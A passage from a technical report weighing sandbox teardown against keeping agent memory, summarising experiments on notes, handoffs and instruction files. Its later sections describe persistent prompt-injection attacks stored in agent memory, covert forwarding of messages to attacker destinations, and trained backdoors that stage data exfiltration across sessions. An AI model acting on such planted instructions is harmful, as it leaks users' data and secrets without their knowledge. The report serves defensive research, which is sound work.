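- All files that later actions need are in designated directories.
- The last action and every process it started have ended, and the controller has recorded the outcome.

The controller then stops sending new actions and checks these conditions. It copies the designated directories to durable storage and writes a recovery record, which lists the saved files and the base environment. It deletes the sandbox only after both steps are done. When the next action is due, it creates a new sandbox from the same base, restores and checks the files, and lets the action run. If any step before the deletion fails, the controller keeps the old sandbox. If the rebuild fails, the agent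 waits while the controller tries again from the saved record.

In tests with live models, 93.4% of the points between actions met the conditions on bug-fixing tasks, and all of them did on scientific data analysis. The bug-fixing runs averaged 397 deletions and 805 seconds of total overhead, or about two seconds per deletion, compared with about four seconds for data analysis. Zhang and colleagues saw no clear loss of accuracy. The percentages may be high partly because of the kind of work tested. An agent that keeps a test server or a database running between actions would fail the second condition much more often.

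Deletion also sometimes saved time. On a machine with 8 GB of memory and many agents, a batch of tasks took 1,276 seconds with TenonAgent and 1,845 seconds when sandboxes always stayed in memory, partly because some runs crashed and had to restart. With one agent, keeping the sandbox was faster. The model in the previous section counts only the delay that deletion adds, so it would overstate the net delay for a provider whose computers are short of memory.

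TenonAgent isn't a security measure, though. It copies the agent's files into each new sandbox, so a malicious script in one of the designated directories comes back every time. An attacker's background program could also prevent the deletion, because TenonAgent keeps any sandbox in which a process from the last action is still running. An operator who wanted the safety benefit would need to delete sandboxes with unexpected processes instead of keeping them.

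### Snapshots from before and after the agent acts

The same snapshot function can help or harm safety, depending on when the operator uses it. Two short example programs from LogRocket happen to show the difference. One installs three data-analysis packages on Modal, saves the files and starts three new sandboxes from the copy. This is a pre-task snapshot, so each sandbox starts without anything from the others. The other program clones a repository on E2B, installs its packages, writes a note that the first step of an analysis is complete, and pauses. When a later program reconnects, all of it is still there. If an agent had done that first step and followed a prompt injection along the way, the results of the injection would also be there.

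Snapshots made before a task can remove most of the setup time. Yuan and colleagues use a simple version of this, caching packages before any agent runs. Sivaraman and colleagues' system, Readie, saves memory as well as files. It analyses about 15,000 scripts to see which packages people use together, and builds a set of small snapshots with those packages already loaded. For each new script, it picks the snapshot that should start it soonest, runs the script in a fresh container and then destroys the container. Restoring a snapshot with one of the three test packages took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds, compared with several seconds to load the package from disk. Across their tests, Readie cut start-up time by a factor of 3 to 22 compared with other approaches that used the same storage. A single snapshot with every package would take longer to restore, because restore time grows by about 3 milliseconds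 per megabyte.

Operators can also start machines before anyone asks for them. Graviet and colleagues recommend keeping pools of waiting machines, some with only the basic tools and others with a repository or its packages already in place. The user then doesn't have to wait for a cold start, and a waiting machine that no agent has used is as clean as a new one.

Operators can't prepare for everything, because agents often don't know at the start what they will need. Sivaraman and colleagues examined 6,833 recorded sessions and found that in 30.8% of them the agent loaded new packages after its first step. In one session the agent classified product reviews by sentiment, then needed other packages to group and plot the reviews, and later another to find their topics. Deleting the environment after such a session also deletes any packages the agent installed. Saving the whole machine would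 preserve them, but also any files that the agent or an attacker left. It is safer to add the missing packages to the setup script and build a new pre-task snapshot from a clean image.

A pre-task snapshot preserves any problems in the setup that produced it. If the setup script downloads a malicious package or leaves a password on the disk or in a program's memory, every task starts with that package or password. Snapshots also lack any security fixes released after they were made. Operators can remove passwords before taking a snapshot and rebuild it regularly to include new fixes, but neither step helps much against a malicious package that the script downloads again at each rebuild.

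A snapshot taken after a task can spread a compromise further than a single persistent machine could. According to *Safe to Resume?*, E2B keeps snapshots until someone deletes them, and one snapshot can start any number of sandboxes. If an operator saved a machine after an unnoticed attack and used the snapshot as a template, every later task would start with the attacker's changes, even if each ran in a new sandbox that was promptly deleted. All of these would be exposed tasks in the model.

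Deleting environments can add little delay where pre-task snapshots work well. If a good snapshot and a quick repository update cut the wait from 201 seconds to five, reusing one environment for 20 tasks would save about a minute and a half instead of 64 minutes. The break-even loss per exposed task in the earlier example would fall from 5.6 hours to about 8 minutes. A pre-task snapshot doesn't reduce the time an agent spends relearning in the same way, because it contains nothing the agent learned while working.

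## Experiments on keeping or discarding what an agent has learned

Pre-task snapshots shorten setup but don't reduce r, the time an agent spends relearning what it knew in earlier tasks. Several experiments from 2026 give a rough idea of the size of r by running the same agent on related work with and without a record of earlier tasks. They mostly found that a short, well-organised record saves effort but has a small and uncertain effect on whether the agent succeeds.

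The simplest way to carry knowledge into a new session is to copy the *full transcript* of the old one, with every message, command and result. A *summary* is a shorter account that a model writes from the transcript. *Written notes* are facts that an agent or a person chooses to record, such as where a module is or how to run its tests. Agent memory usually consists of notes, and so do instruction files such as AGENTS.md.

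None of these changes the model itself. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (Xu, Dai and Zhang, 2026) points out that the model's weights (the numbers it acquired in training) are the same in every session. Whatever such an agent has learned on the job is stored as text, so deleting the text returns the agent to its starting state.

Xu and colleagues also argue that notes can teach a model less than further training could. Suppose a job involves the 190 possible pairs of 20 concepts, and the model handles a pair correctly 60% of the time without a note and always with one. To reach 90% overall, the notes must cover three quarters of the pairs, or 143 of them. A model trained on examples might learn the general rule from far fewer. But the argument fails wherever the model can work out the rule from examples in its context.

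### Related tasks in one repository

Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues (2026), in *REM*, tested notes under conditions close to teardown by default. Their agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, tried to fix 99 bugs, each in its own container, so only text could carry over from earlier work. That text came from 300 earlier runs on other bugs. The benchmark identifies one related run from the same repository for each task. A task counted as solved if the agent's fix passed tests the agent had not seen.

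REM condenses each earlier run into a note of about 270 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write and providers charge for). The note lists the files and functions involved, the cause of the bug, the fix and the tests. The agent receives the note that seems most relevant. If it later fails a test, it also sees the edits from the run described in that note for one turn. The costs below weight each token by its price relative to that of an ordinary input token.

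| What the agent received | Repeats | Solved | Weighted tokens per task | Turns | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 24.9% | 452,000 | 70 | 11.9 |
| REM's note, and edits after a failed test | 3 | 27.6% | 374,000 | 65 | 8.8 |
| Summary of the related run | 1 | 23.2% | 378,000 | 67 | 13.7 |
| Full transcript of the related run | 1 | 24.2% | 768,000 | 50 | 9.5 |
| Summary of an unrelated run | 1 | 23.2% | 431,000 | 72 | 14.4 |

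The improvement of 2.7 points in the share of bugs solved could easily be chance. Over 297 paired attempts, the agent succeeded only with REM in 20 and only without it in 12. If REM made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. The 17% fall in cost is better evidence that REM helps. The time saving of about three minutes per task is close to the median setup time of 201 seconds, but this estimate is rough because the agent without memory averaged 14.5 minutes in one repeat and 11.9 over all three.

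Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison on five models and found that the notes hurt the two strongest. Their solve rates fell by 2 to 9 percentage points in every version tried, with Claude Opus 4.8 dropping from 47.5% to 39.4%. The three weaker models' solve rates rose by 1 to 4 percentage points with the note alone. Chen and colleagues suggest that a note about another bug hinders an agent that would have found the fault unaided. They ran each model only once, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

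Li, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *CoReMem*, studied something closer to a persistent environment. They used chains of real issues from one repository, and each task began with the files that the previous task had left. The agent's session history did not carry over unless a memory system preserved part of it. Their own notes, which the agent writes at the end of a task, consist mainly of file locations and test commands. They tested six models on 96 follow-up tasks. The results for the strongest, Claude Opus 5.5, were as follows:

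| What crossed to the next task | Solved | Steps | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 38.5% | 12.6 | $0.237 |
| Files and recent transcript | 40.6% | 10.4 | $0.238 |
| Files and CoReMem notes | 38.5% | 11.8 | $0.205 |
| Files and notes from ReasoningBank, another memory system | 40.6% | 14.2 | $0.403 |

Each row is a single run, and a difference of 2.1 points is only two tasks. Chen and colleagues' notes had hurt Opus 4.8's performance. Notes did not hurt Opus 5.5's here, but the main benefit was saving about three cents per task. Notes reduced the number of steps for all six models, but the reduction was statistically clear for only three (9 to 13%). Li and colleagues ran a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model several times, and its share of solved tasks rose from 21.0% to 23.4% with notes. Notes saved 13% of steps when the next task touched files that earlier fixes had changed,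 and 6% when it did not.

Li and colleagues also removed parts of the transcript to see which ones the next task needed. The next task took more steps when they removed the commands or the repository content that the agent had read, but not when they removed the agent's reasoning. Their notes were 6% as long as the transcript and kept the full median saving of two steps. This is consistent with Chen and colleagues' finding that their agent referred to 69% of the file and function names in REM's notes, but only 27% of those in a full transcript.

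The harness, the software around the model, can matter more than any of this. When Li and colleagues moved the same Qwen model to OpenHands, the model solved 10.6% of the tasks with files only, 16.5% with their notes and 21.8% with ReasoningBank. ReasoningBank doubled the files-only success rate but used more than twice as many tokens. It isn't clear why memory helped so much more in OpenHands.

Most of these differences amount to only a few tasks, which is a reason for caution. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) tested a harness that reminded a small Gemma model of its most recent finding after earlier material had dropped out of the context. The model solved 47 of 98 tasks with the reminder and 48 without it, although on the first 48 tasks it had solved 29 with the reminder and 25 without. When the model repeated a task under the same conditions, the result differed in roughly a fifth of cases.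 The experiment tested memory within a task rather than between tasks, but the same noise affects both.

Some useful knowledge isn't tied to a repository. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) reports that memories from other kinds of coding work improved results across several benchmarks, and that general insights helped more than detailed records. An operator could keep these general insights while deleting everything specific to one customer's code.

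### What each form costs in tokens

The harness resends the context at every turn, so providers cache the unchanged part to reduce the cost. According to Chen and colleagues, as of October 2026 Anthropic charged 1.25 times the price of a fresh input token to write a token to the cache, 0.1 times that price to read it back, and 5 times that price for an output token.

Suppose an agent finishes a session with a 100,000-token transcript, and its next task will take 50 turns. A summary is 400 tokens long and a set of notes is 300, close to the sizes in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Any text carried into the new task is written to the cache once and read from it 49 times, so each token costs 1.25 + 49 × 0.1 = 6.15 units.

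- Carrying the full transcript costs 615,000 units. Without caching, it would cost 5 million.
- To produce the summary after the cache has expired, a model has to read the transcript afresh (100,000 units) and write 400 tokens (2,000). Carrying the summary adds about 2,500, for a total of roughly 104,000.
- To produce the notes, the agent takes one more turn at the end of its old session, while the transcript is still in the cache. Reading costs 10,000 units, writing 1,500 and carrying about 1,800, for a total of roughly 13,000.

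At an assumed price of $3 per million fresh input tokens, the transcript costs about $1.85, the summary 31 cents and the notes 4 cents. The summary costs more than the notes mainly because it is written after the cache expires, and it would also cost about 4 cents if written before then. For a second 50-turn task, the transcript would cost another $1.85, while the summary or the notes would cost less than a cent.

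These costs are worthwhile only if the agent saves enough turns. Chen and colleagues' agent without memory used about 6,400 units per turn, so the notes in this example recover their cost if they save a little over two turns. The transcript would have to save 96 turns, more than the 70 that the average task took. In the experiment, the agent read about half of each transcript and finished 20 turns sooner, but the task still cost 70% more. A transcript adds less to the cost of a short task because the agent rereads it fewer times. That helps explain why it added almost nothing to the cost of Opus 5.5's follow-up tasks, which took 10 to 13 steps.

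### Taking over unfinished work

An agent probably loses more when it has to continue a half-finished task than when it starts a related one. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, measured this by stopping an agent partway through 75 bug-fixing tasks. They stopped it at up to three points: after its first edit to the code, after its first test result, and after its first edit following a failed test. This gave 181 half-finished repositories. A new agent then continued from exactly the same files, with different amounts of information about what its predecessor had done. Here are the results when both agents ran the same Qwen model:

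| What the new agent received | Solved | Median actions and results | Prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 46.4% | 99 | 1.63 million |
| Files and full transcript | 52.5% | 41 | 811,000 |
| Files and summary | 51.4% | 53 | 602,000 |
| Files and structured notes | 50.8% | 55 | 660,000 |

With only the files, the new agent needed nearly twice as many actions as it did with a summary or notes. The pattern was the same when Gemma or Devstral, two other open models, took over from Qwen. Across all three models, giving the new agent some form of history cut prompt tokens by 42 to 63%. The full transcript saved the most actions, but it made the opening prompt about nine times as long as notes did. Notes and summaries used fewer prompt tokens in total than the transcript when Qwen took over, but slightly more when Gemma did and nearly 40% more when Devstral did.

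The effect on success was again less certain. Notes and summaries clearly helped Devstral, raising its success rate by 9 to 11 percentage points, but the gains for Qwen and Gemma could have been due to chance. The overall success rates were also inflated for every version, because in 61 of the 181 cases the predecessor had already fixed the bug and the new agent only had to avoid breaking it. In the 110 cases that only needed finishing, agents with just the files succeeded 14 to 24% of the time, compared with 24 to 28% for agents with the best form of history.

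The new agent had to do the most work when its predecessor had just responded to a failed test. The files show that someone changed a function, but not which test failed or why that change seemed promising. So if an operator keeps the machine but discards the session log, the next agent may still have to relearn a lot.

### Anthropic's 39% figure

Anthropic has reported a much larger gain with its memory tool, which lets an agent read and write files outside its context. In *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform*, from September 2025, Anthropic says that the memory tool and *context editing* together improved performance on an internal set of complex search tasks by 39% over the baseline. Context editing, which removes old tool results as the context approaches its limit, improved performance by 29% on its own.

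If the 29% gain from context editing and the 39% gain from combining it with the memory tool are relative to the same baseline score, adding the memory tool raised the score by only about 8%. A baseline of 50 points, for example, would rise to 64.5 with context editing and to 69.5 with both. Anthropic doesn't report the actual scores, the number of tasks or a result for the memory tool alone, so readers can't tell how much of the 8% is noise.

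Anthropic also does not say whether notes from one task were available in the next. During one long search, an agent could use the tool to save findings before context editing removed them, which would help even if the operator erased the files afterwards. The 39% is therefore weak evidence of how much agents lose by starting each task without earlier knowledge. The 84% cut in token use that Anthropic reports comes from a separate web-search test of context editing, in which agents without context editing ran out of context.

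### Instruction files

Notes in a repository are the easiest to keep, because every new machine gets them when it clones the code. There is little evidence that they help agents solve more tasks. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four combinations of agent and model on 300 tasks from popular repositories and 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known repositories whose developers had written instruction files.

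Model-generated files lowered success by 0.5% on the popular repositories and 2% on the others, while the developers' own files raised it by 2.4%. None of these changes was statistically significant, but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. Generated files raised the cost of a task by 20 to 23%, and developers' files raised it by up to 19%.

The agents did follow the instruction files. They used a package manager called uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise, and they ran more tests and read more of the code. But descriptions of how the repository was organised did not help them find the relevant files sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend that developers limit instruction files to requirements an agent couldn't find elsewhere in the repository. The extra testing may also have benefits that a pass-or-fail score misses,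 such as more secure or efficient code, but the study did not measure these.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) found a similar result with newer models, in 288 runs on up to 17 tasks from three repositories. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 solved 53.3% of its attempts without the instruction file and 55.6% with it. Codex with GPT-5.5 solved 58.8% without it and 56.9% with it. With so few tasks, the experiment had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point difference, so it can't rule out a useful gain. In one near miss, the agent had to renew login tokens before they expired, but it wrote code that waited for a failure and tried again. Khatri attributes such failures to poor design choices rather than missing facts about the repository.

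One file, which included a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes, did save time in a repository called opshin. Claude Code ran the full suite 3.7 times per attempt without the file and 2.4 times with it, and the average attempt fell from 45 minutes to 34. The saving was measured on five tasks, in an analysis that Khatri had not planned. Codex showed no saving, and in another repository Claude Code was slightly slower with the file. Khatri also cites an earlier study by Lulla and colleagues, in which AGENTS.md files shortened runs and reduced output.

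The notes in the takeover experiment saved much more effort than instruction files, perhaps because the notes described the exact work that the next agent had to finish, while instruction files contain general advice. An instruction file is most useful when it contains a fact like opshin's warning, which is short, applies to nearly every task and takes a lot of work to discover.

### Fresh contexts and summarised ones

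Keeping more history can also make an agent perform worse. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. In an engineering report on long coding projects, Anthropic observes that models tend to lose coherence as this window fills. Some also start to wrap up their work early because they seem to be near the limit, which the company calls "context anxiety".

An operator can respond in two ways. In *compaction*, the harness replaces the earlier part of the conversation with a summary, and the same session continues. In a *context reset*, the harness clears the conversation, and a fresh agent starts from a file that describes the current state and the next steps. Anthropic found that compaction wasn't enough for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which still tended to stop early, so it built its harness around resets. Resets made the harness more complicated, added delay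 and used more tokens. They also didn't help if the handoff file left out something the next agent needed.

The early stopping had largely disappeared with Claude Opus 4.5, so Anthropic dropped the resets and ran each agent in one continuous session with automatic compaction. Anthropic cites the early stopping as an example of how assumptions built into a harness become outdated as models improve. These are engineers' accounts of their own projects rather than controlled comparisons, but they suggest that the best choice depends on the model. Operators can also combine methods. According to Anthropic, Claude Code uses compaction for long conversations and separate memory files for knowledge that should last between sessions.

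Chen and colleagues' results are similar. When their agent received the full transcript of a related run, 11 of its 99 patches could not be applied to the code, compared with an average of 7 without memory, and three runs overflowed the context window. Some models therefore do better when they start with a clean conversation, and r could be negative for an operator whose only alternative is to carry everything forward. The harness can clear the conversation without replacing the machine or deleting its files, as in the hourly restarts described earlier.

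### Wrong and outdated notes

Plainly irrelevant notes seem to do agents little harm. When Chen and colleagues gave an agent a summary of an unrelated run, it mentioned only 3% of the names in the summary and solved as many tasks as it did without memory in the same repeat. When Li and colleagues gave their Qwen model notes from a different repository, its average number of steps hardly changed.

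A note that is plausible but no longer true is probably more harmful, and these experiments offer little evidence about such notes. Chen and colleagues did not measure how notes go out of date as a code base changes, and Li and colleagues leave maintaining notes over a long history to future work. But Li and colleagues did run into one version of the problem, in a set of tasks that started from a new copy of the code. They changed the instructions for writing notes, telling the agent that its edits would be absent from the next session and that it should not summarise them. The same problem arises if an agent records a bug as fixed and then deletes its machine before anyone merges the fix. The next agent may build on code that doesn't exist.

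KC and Budathoki told each new agent to treat the handoff as historical evidence and to check the repository before relying on it. Developers using Anthropic's hosted agents can export an agent's memory files and control what it retains, according to *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*. A scheduled process that Anthropic calls "dreaming" reviews past sessions and reorganises the notes, either automatically or with a developer's approval. Reviewing the notes also matters because they can carry a prompt injection into later sessions.

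### Losses from the machine and losses from memory

The takeover experiment helps separate the two kinds of loss because KC and Budathoki held the files constant. If the first agent had pushed its half-finished branch before the operator deleted the machine, a new agent on a new machine would have nearly the same code as the agent that received only files, and would face much the same extra work. If the first agent had also pushed a progress file, the new agent would be in nearly the same position as the agent that received notes. The difference between 99 actions and about 54 therefore comes mostly from lost memory, which keeping the machine would not restore.

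Notes also remain useful after the machine is deleted. Chen and colleagues' savings came from agents that started every task in a new container. In another test, on the SWE-Bench-CL benchmark, Li and colleagues reset the code between tasks and kept only the notes. Their Qwen model still took 14% fewer steps, and its solve rate was 5 points higher. They report an even larger saving on a third set of tasks, but their paper is inconsistent about whether the files were also kept.

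Deleting a machine destroys some things that notes can't replace, such as unpushed edits and running processes. A note that describes a six-hour computation doesn't contain its output. None of these experiments compared kept and deleted machines using the same tasks and notes, so the size of this loss is unknown. It is probably small for ordinary bug fixes and much larger for data analysis or long computations.

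In the model, r depends mainly on whether the operator deletes the notes along with the machine. If so, Chen and colleagues' three minutes would raise the break-even loss per exposed task from 5.6 to nearly 11 hours in the 20-task example, and opshin's ten minutes would raise it to about 23 hours. Keeping the notes avoids most of that increase, but any compromise that spreads through them also survives. Keeping them therefore lowers r but may raise f, the share of compromises that deletion fails to remove.

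## Attack experiments on state that survives a session

Notes that save an agent work in its next session can also carry an attacker's instructions there. In such an attack, hostile text reaches the agent in one session and the agent stores it. In a later session, possibly long after the attacker has left, the agent reads the text and does something its user didn't ask for. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to stored cross-site scripting, an attack on websites in which someone saves malicious code on a page and the code runs in the browser of each later visitor.

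Deletion prevents the later session from reading the text only if it removes whatever stores the text. Several experiments from 2026 measure how often agents complete the four steps. They differ in what the researchers discarded between sessions, so they help show what teardown would have stopped.

### How hostile text gets stored

Xie and colleagues built 486 test cases around shopping, travel and finance agents, each with a memory, a workspace of files and 14 tools. The agent first receives a hostile request and may store something. The researchers then end the session, discard the conversation but keep the sandbox, and send an innocent request in a new session. On average, the five models they tested stored the hostile content in 77% of attempts. In the new session, the agent read it in 86% of those cases and, after reading it, did what the attacker wanted 65% of the time. The whole sequence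 succeeded in 42% of attempts.

In the shopping tests, the attack succeeded in 35% of attempts on GLM-5.1 and 28% on Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, but the two were vulnerable at different stages. GLM-5.1 stored the content in only 37% of attempts but acted on it every time it read it. Llama stored it in 96% of attempts and acted on it in 40% of the cases where it read it.

In *ZoneClaw*, Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested a less direct attack, in which the attacker never addresses the agent. They used OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that keeps its memory and standing instructions in text files and loads them at the start of every session. The agent's task is to go through unread email, a work chat, a forum post or a seller's listing and update its memory. Most of the material contains facts worth saving, but one item comes from the attacker and looks like a routine change of procedure.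 They ran each of the four scenarios 15 times with the user starting the task and 15 times with a schedule starting it.

With Claude Sonnet 4.6, six of the eight combinations put the hostile claim into the files that OpenClaw loads at start-up in every trial. The two email combinations scored 0.85 and 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives less weight to files the agent doesn't load automatically.

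Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Memory*, had much less success at this step. In early attempts, they found it difficult to make Claude Code and Codex overwrite their own instruction files with hostile text from outside. The different tasks may explain this. Ma and colleagues' user asks the agent to save things from its messages, and Xie and colleagues' agent receives the hostile text as a request. An assistant that takes notes on its email every morning is therefore probably easier to attack this way than a coding agent that rarely edits its instruction files. But an attacker may not need the agent to edit the file because, as Gadgil and colleagues point out, people copy instruction files from public repositories, along with anything harmful in them.

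### From stored text to action

Where the agent stores the text affects whether a later session reads it. In Xie and colleagues' tests, text in files that the agent loads automatically always reached the later session. Text that the agent had to search for reached it only about half the time, mostly because the agent didn't search.

The success rate also depended on the attacker's aim, at 74% for planting a false fact, 36% for changing the agent's actions and 7% for changing its preferences. An agent usually has no competing information about a new "fact", but it often has its own criteria for choosing between products or flights.

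In Ma and colleagues' tests without a defence, the agent acted on the planted claim in 97 of 120 trials. In half of the trials, the claim was meant to make the agent send an extra copy of a message to a destination the attacker had chosen, and this worked in 49 of 60. In all 49, the agent also completed the user's task, so the user would have seen nothing wrong. In the other 60 trials, the claim was meant to replace a trusted source of information, such as a documentation site, and this worked in 48.

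A stored note can influence an agent even when the agent hasn't mistaken something malicious for something safe. In a separate test, Ma and colleagues put a note in memory describing a harmless habit of adding a short review of risks to written documents. GPT-5.5 never added the review without the note, and added it in 14 of 30 tasks with it. It never added the review when the user's request contradicted the note. Notes are useful because agents follow them by default, but a hostile note can look just like a legitimate one. Xie and colleagues tested four publicly available prompt injection detectors, and the best caught 15% of the hostile text in the first session and 36% in the second.

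### Repeating an attack after a harmless session

Gadgil and colleagues studied what happens once the text is in place by putting hostile instructions directly into the files of a workspace they built for a fictional software engineer. The first session gave the agent a routine task in which the instructions could take effect. The second gave it a harmless, unrelated task, such as writing an overview of the project. The third repeated the attack with a routine task similar to the first. The table gives, for the first and third sessions separately, the share of ten runs in which the attack worked.

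| Model | Expose a private key | Install a vulnerable package | Recommend a brand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60% → 100% | 80% → 10% | 10% → 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% → 0% | 70% → 90% | 0% → 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 40% → 20% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% → 0% | 80% → 10% | 100% → 90% |

In the two cases where the rate fell from 80% to 10%, the package was usually still on the machine from the first session. The agent had no reason to install it again, so the falls aren't evidence of improvement. If the machine were deleted after the first session, the package would be gone, but the instruction to install it would still be in the notes, and the agent would probably follow it again.

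Haiku's rise from 60% to 100% also came from a project file left over from the first session, in which the agent had written the harmful code. In the third session, the agent treated that file as an example to follow. If the agent had pushed the file, every later clone would include it. Otherwise, deleting the machine would have removed the example, and the rate might have stayed nearer 60%.

The agents sometimes removed or copied the planted instructions. GPT-5.2 removed the instruction about the private key in all ten runs, and GPT-5.5 removed it in eight. Opus 4.7 refused to follow it in every run but never removed it from the file. Gadgil and colleagues note that a weaker model could then act on it in a later session, for example if the user switches to a cheaper one. GPT-5.2 never installed the package, but in one example it copied the instruction to AGENTS.md, the most trusted file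 in the workspace. An agent may therefore make a compromise worse or end it before the operator deletes the environment, whereas in the simple model a compromise lasts until deletion.

Memory can also let an attack proceed in stages, each in a session with the access it needs. In *Stateful Agent Backdoors* (May 2026), Dai, Tang and colleagues trained hidden behaviour into small open models, as an attacker might before publishing one for others to download. A trigger appears once, in the first session. The agent records its progress in memory, collects information in a session that has access to files, and sends it out in a later session that has access to the network. No session has both, and the agent does nothing harmful in the sessions between. The complete attack, over five sessions with a fresh conversation each time, succeeded in 72 to 95% of runs depending on the model. In OpenClaw,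 it succeeded in 85% of runs for both models tested.

This is an example of the simple model's multi-step attack. If the operator cleared the memory after each session, Dai and colleagues' agent would lose its record of which step it had reached and any information it had collected. But the hidden behaviour would remain in the agent's model, and another trigger could activate it.

### Restarting an agent and replacing its machine

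Restarting an agent can change little beyond ending the conversation, as Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) show in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*. They wrote 406 attack tasks for OpenClaw and two variants with added security, NemoClaw and SeClaw. In 20 of the tasks, the first conversation plants an instruction in memory. The researchers then restart the agent's main program and test in a second conversation whether the instruction still affects the agent. The restart clears the conversation but not the disk, so the agent loads the same memory file as before.

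These 20 tasks are part of a group of 60 on stored state. On OpenClaw, attacks in this group succeeded in 78% of tasks with GPT-5.1-Codex, 77% with GPT-5.4, 60% with Gemini 3 Flash, 53% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10% with Claude Opus 4.6. The low rate for Opus shows that the choice of model can matter as much as any reset of the environment.

A restart can even help an attacker. Another 20 tasks use a malicious plug-in, a program that runs inside the agent's main program and starts whenever the agent does, so restarting an infected agent runs it again. The attack succeeded every time on OpenClaw and NemoClaw, whichever model the agent used, because the plug-in runs without involving the model. It always failed on SeClaw, which doesn't load plug-ins of this kind. Deleting the machine and starting from a clean image would remove the plug-in, unless the setup script reinstalls it.

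The experiments discarded different things before the session in which they tested the attack:

| Study | What changed before the later session | What carried over |
|---|---|---|
| Gadgil and colleagues | New session | Workspace files and installed packages |
| Xie and colleagues | New session without the old conversation | The sandbox, with its files and memory |
| Niu and colleagues, 20 restart tasks | Main program restarted | Everything on disk |
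| Dai and colleagues | New session without the old conversation | Agent memory |
| Ma and colleagues | New container and new process | Memory and instruction files |

Ma and colleagues' design comes closest to teardown. Their second task ran in a fresh container, and only the text files carried over from the first. The attack still succeeded in 97 of 120 trials, so replacing the container doesn't stop an attack that travels in memory. But they didn't test a version that kept the old container or one that started with clean memory, so their results can't show how much protection deletion adds.

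None of these studies compares deleting a machine with keeping it. A direct test would plant some attacks on the machine and others in memory, then run the same later tasks under four conditions: keep both, delete only the machine, clear only the memory, or remove both. The nearest evidence on restoring a clean copy is the backup experiment described earlier. Niu and colleagues run every task in a fresh container and delete it afterwards so that leftovers from one test can't affect the next, but they don't measure how well this works.

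### Which layer carried each attack

Without a direct test, the best available guide is where each attack was stored. The last column below is inferred from how each experiment worked, except for Ma and colleagues' result.

| Attack | What carried it forward | Effect of deleting only the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, all scenarios | Memory and instruction files | Attack continues |
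| Gadgil and colleagues, planted instructions | Instruction and preference files | Attack continues if the files come back with the repository or memory |
| Gadgil and colleagues, results of the first session | Installed package and new project code | Package goes, and code goes unless the agent pushed it |
| Xie and colleagues | Agent memory, workspace files and data held by connected tools | Workspace files go, and the rest survives if stored elsewhere |
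| Niu and colleagues, 50 memory tasks | Memory files | Attack continues if memory is stored elsewhere |
| Niu and colleagues, 30 plug-in and configuration tasks | Programs and settings on the machine | Attack stops if the image and setup are clean |
| Dai and colleagues | Agent memory and the model itself | Attack continues if memory is stored elsewhere |

Most of the attacks relied on agent memory or instruction files, so whether deleting the environment stops them depends largely on where the operator stores those. OpenClaw normally keeps them on the same disk as everything else. Deleting that whole disk without keeping a copy would end most of these attacks, but it would also erase everything the assistant had learned about its user. Where a hosted service stores memory outside the machine, hostile notes survive the deletion along with the rest of the memory.

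Removing the software that delivered an attack has the same weakness. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyses add-ons that people install to give an agent new abilities. A malicious add-on can write to AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, or change the agent's settings, and those changes remain after the user removes the add-on.

Some of Niu and colleagues' tasks involve no hostile text. In 20 of the memory tasks, the user asks the agent to debug a connection and save what it finds, and the agent saves working passwords in its notes. It can then repeat them in response to an innocent question in a later session. In 10 other tasks, an agent picks up passwords that another agent left in a shared workspace. Separate disposable machines would largely prevent the problem in the shared workspace, but they wouldn't remove passwords from notes that the operator keeps.

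### Separating memory into zones

Because keeping memory has clear benefits, Ma and colleagues tried to make the agent's memory safer instead of deleting it. Their defence, also called ZoneClaw, divides the memory into three zones. A policy zone holds the user's rules, and no part of the agent can edit it. A trusted zone holds information the agent may act on. An untrusted zone holds claims from outside sources, which the agent keeps for reference only.

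Four processes share the work. An observer reads outside material and writes claims into the untrusted zone, but can't take outward actions. Only a gatekeeper can move a claim into the trusted zone, after comparing it with the user's rules and the trusted memory. A planner and an executor carry out the user's task without reading the untrusted zone. An attacker's email can therefore get a claim into memory, but the claim can't guide the agent unless it fits with information the attacker couldn't edit.

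With Claude Sonnet 4.6, zoning reduced the number of successful attacks from 97 to 0 in 120 trials. Across four models, it reduced them from 372 to 6 in 480 trials. The agent still saved the hostile claims in 119 of the 120 Sonnet trials, so the defence didn't work by stopping the agent from saving them. In another test, the gatekeeper promoted all the useful facts in each of 30 trials and never promoted the hostile claim in 30 others.

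Each part of the design contributed to the defence. Without any defence, 50 of 60 attacks succeeded. When Ma and colleagues removed the zones from the design, 39 succeeded, and when they copied every claim into the trusted zone without review, 34 did. When the gatekeeper reviewed claims but couldn't compare them with trusted memory, it let through 46 of the 60 attacks. Only 5 of those succeeded, because the executor often declined to act on them.

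The agent completed the user's task in 114 of 120 trials with zoning, compared with 71 without it. This overstates the benefit to ordinary work, because in half of the trials a successful attack makes the answer wrong by definition. In the other half, where the attack leaves the user's task intact, the agent completed 55 of 60 tasks with zoning and 59 without it. That is a better estimate of zoning's effect on ordinary work, although with so few trials the difference could be chance. Running the processes one after another also adds delay.

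Ma and colleagues compared zoning with four existing defences, the best of which let 60 of 120 attacks succeed. The comparison probably favours zoning, because the other defences were designed for a different setting and adapted for this test. They also tried two attacks designed with knowledge of the zones. Neither succeeded in 15 trials, but a determined attacker could try many more variations.

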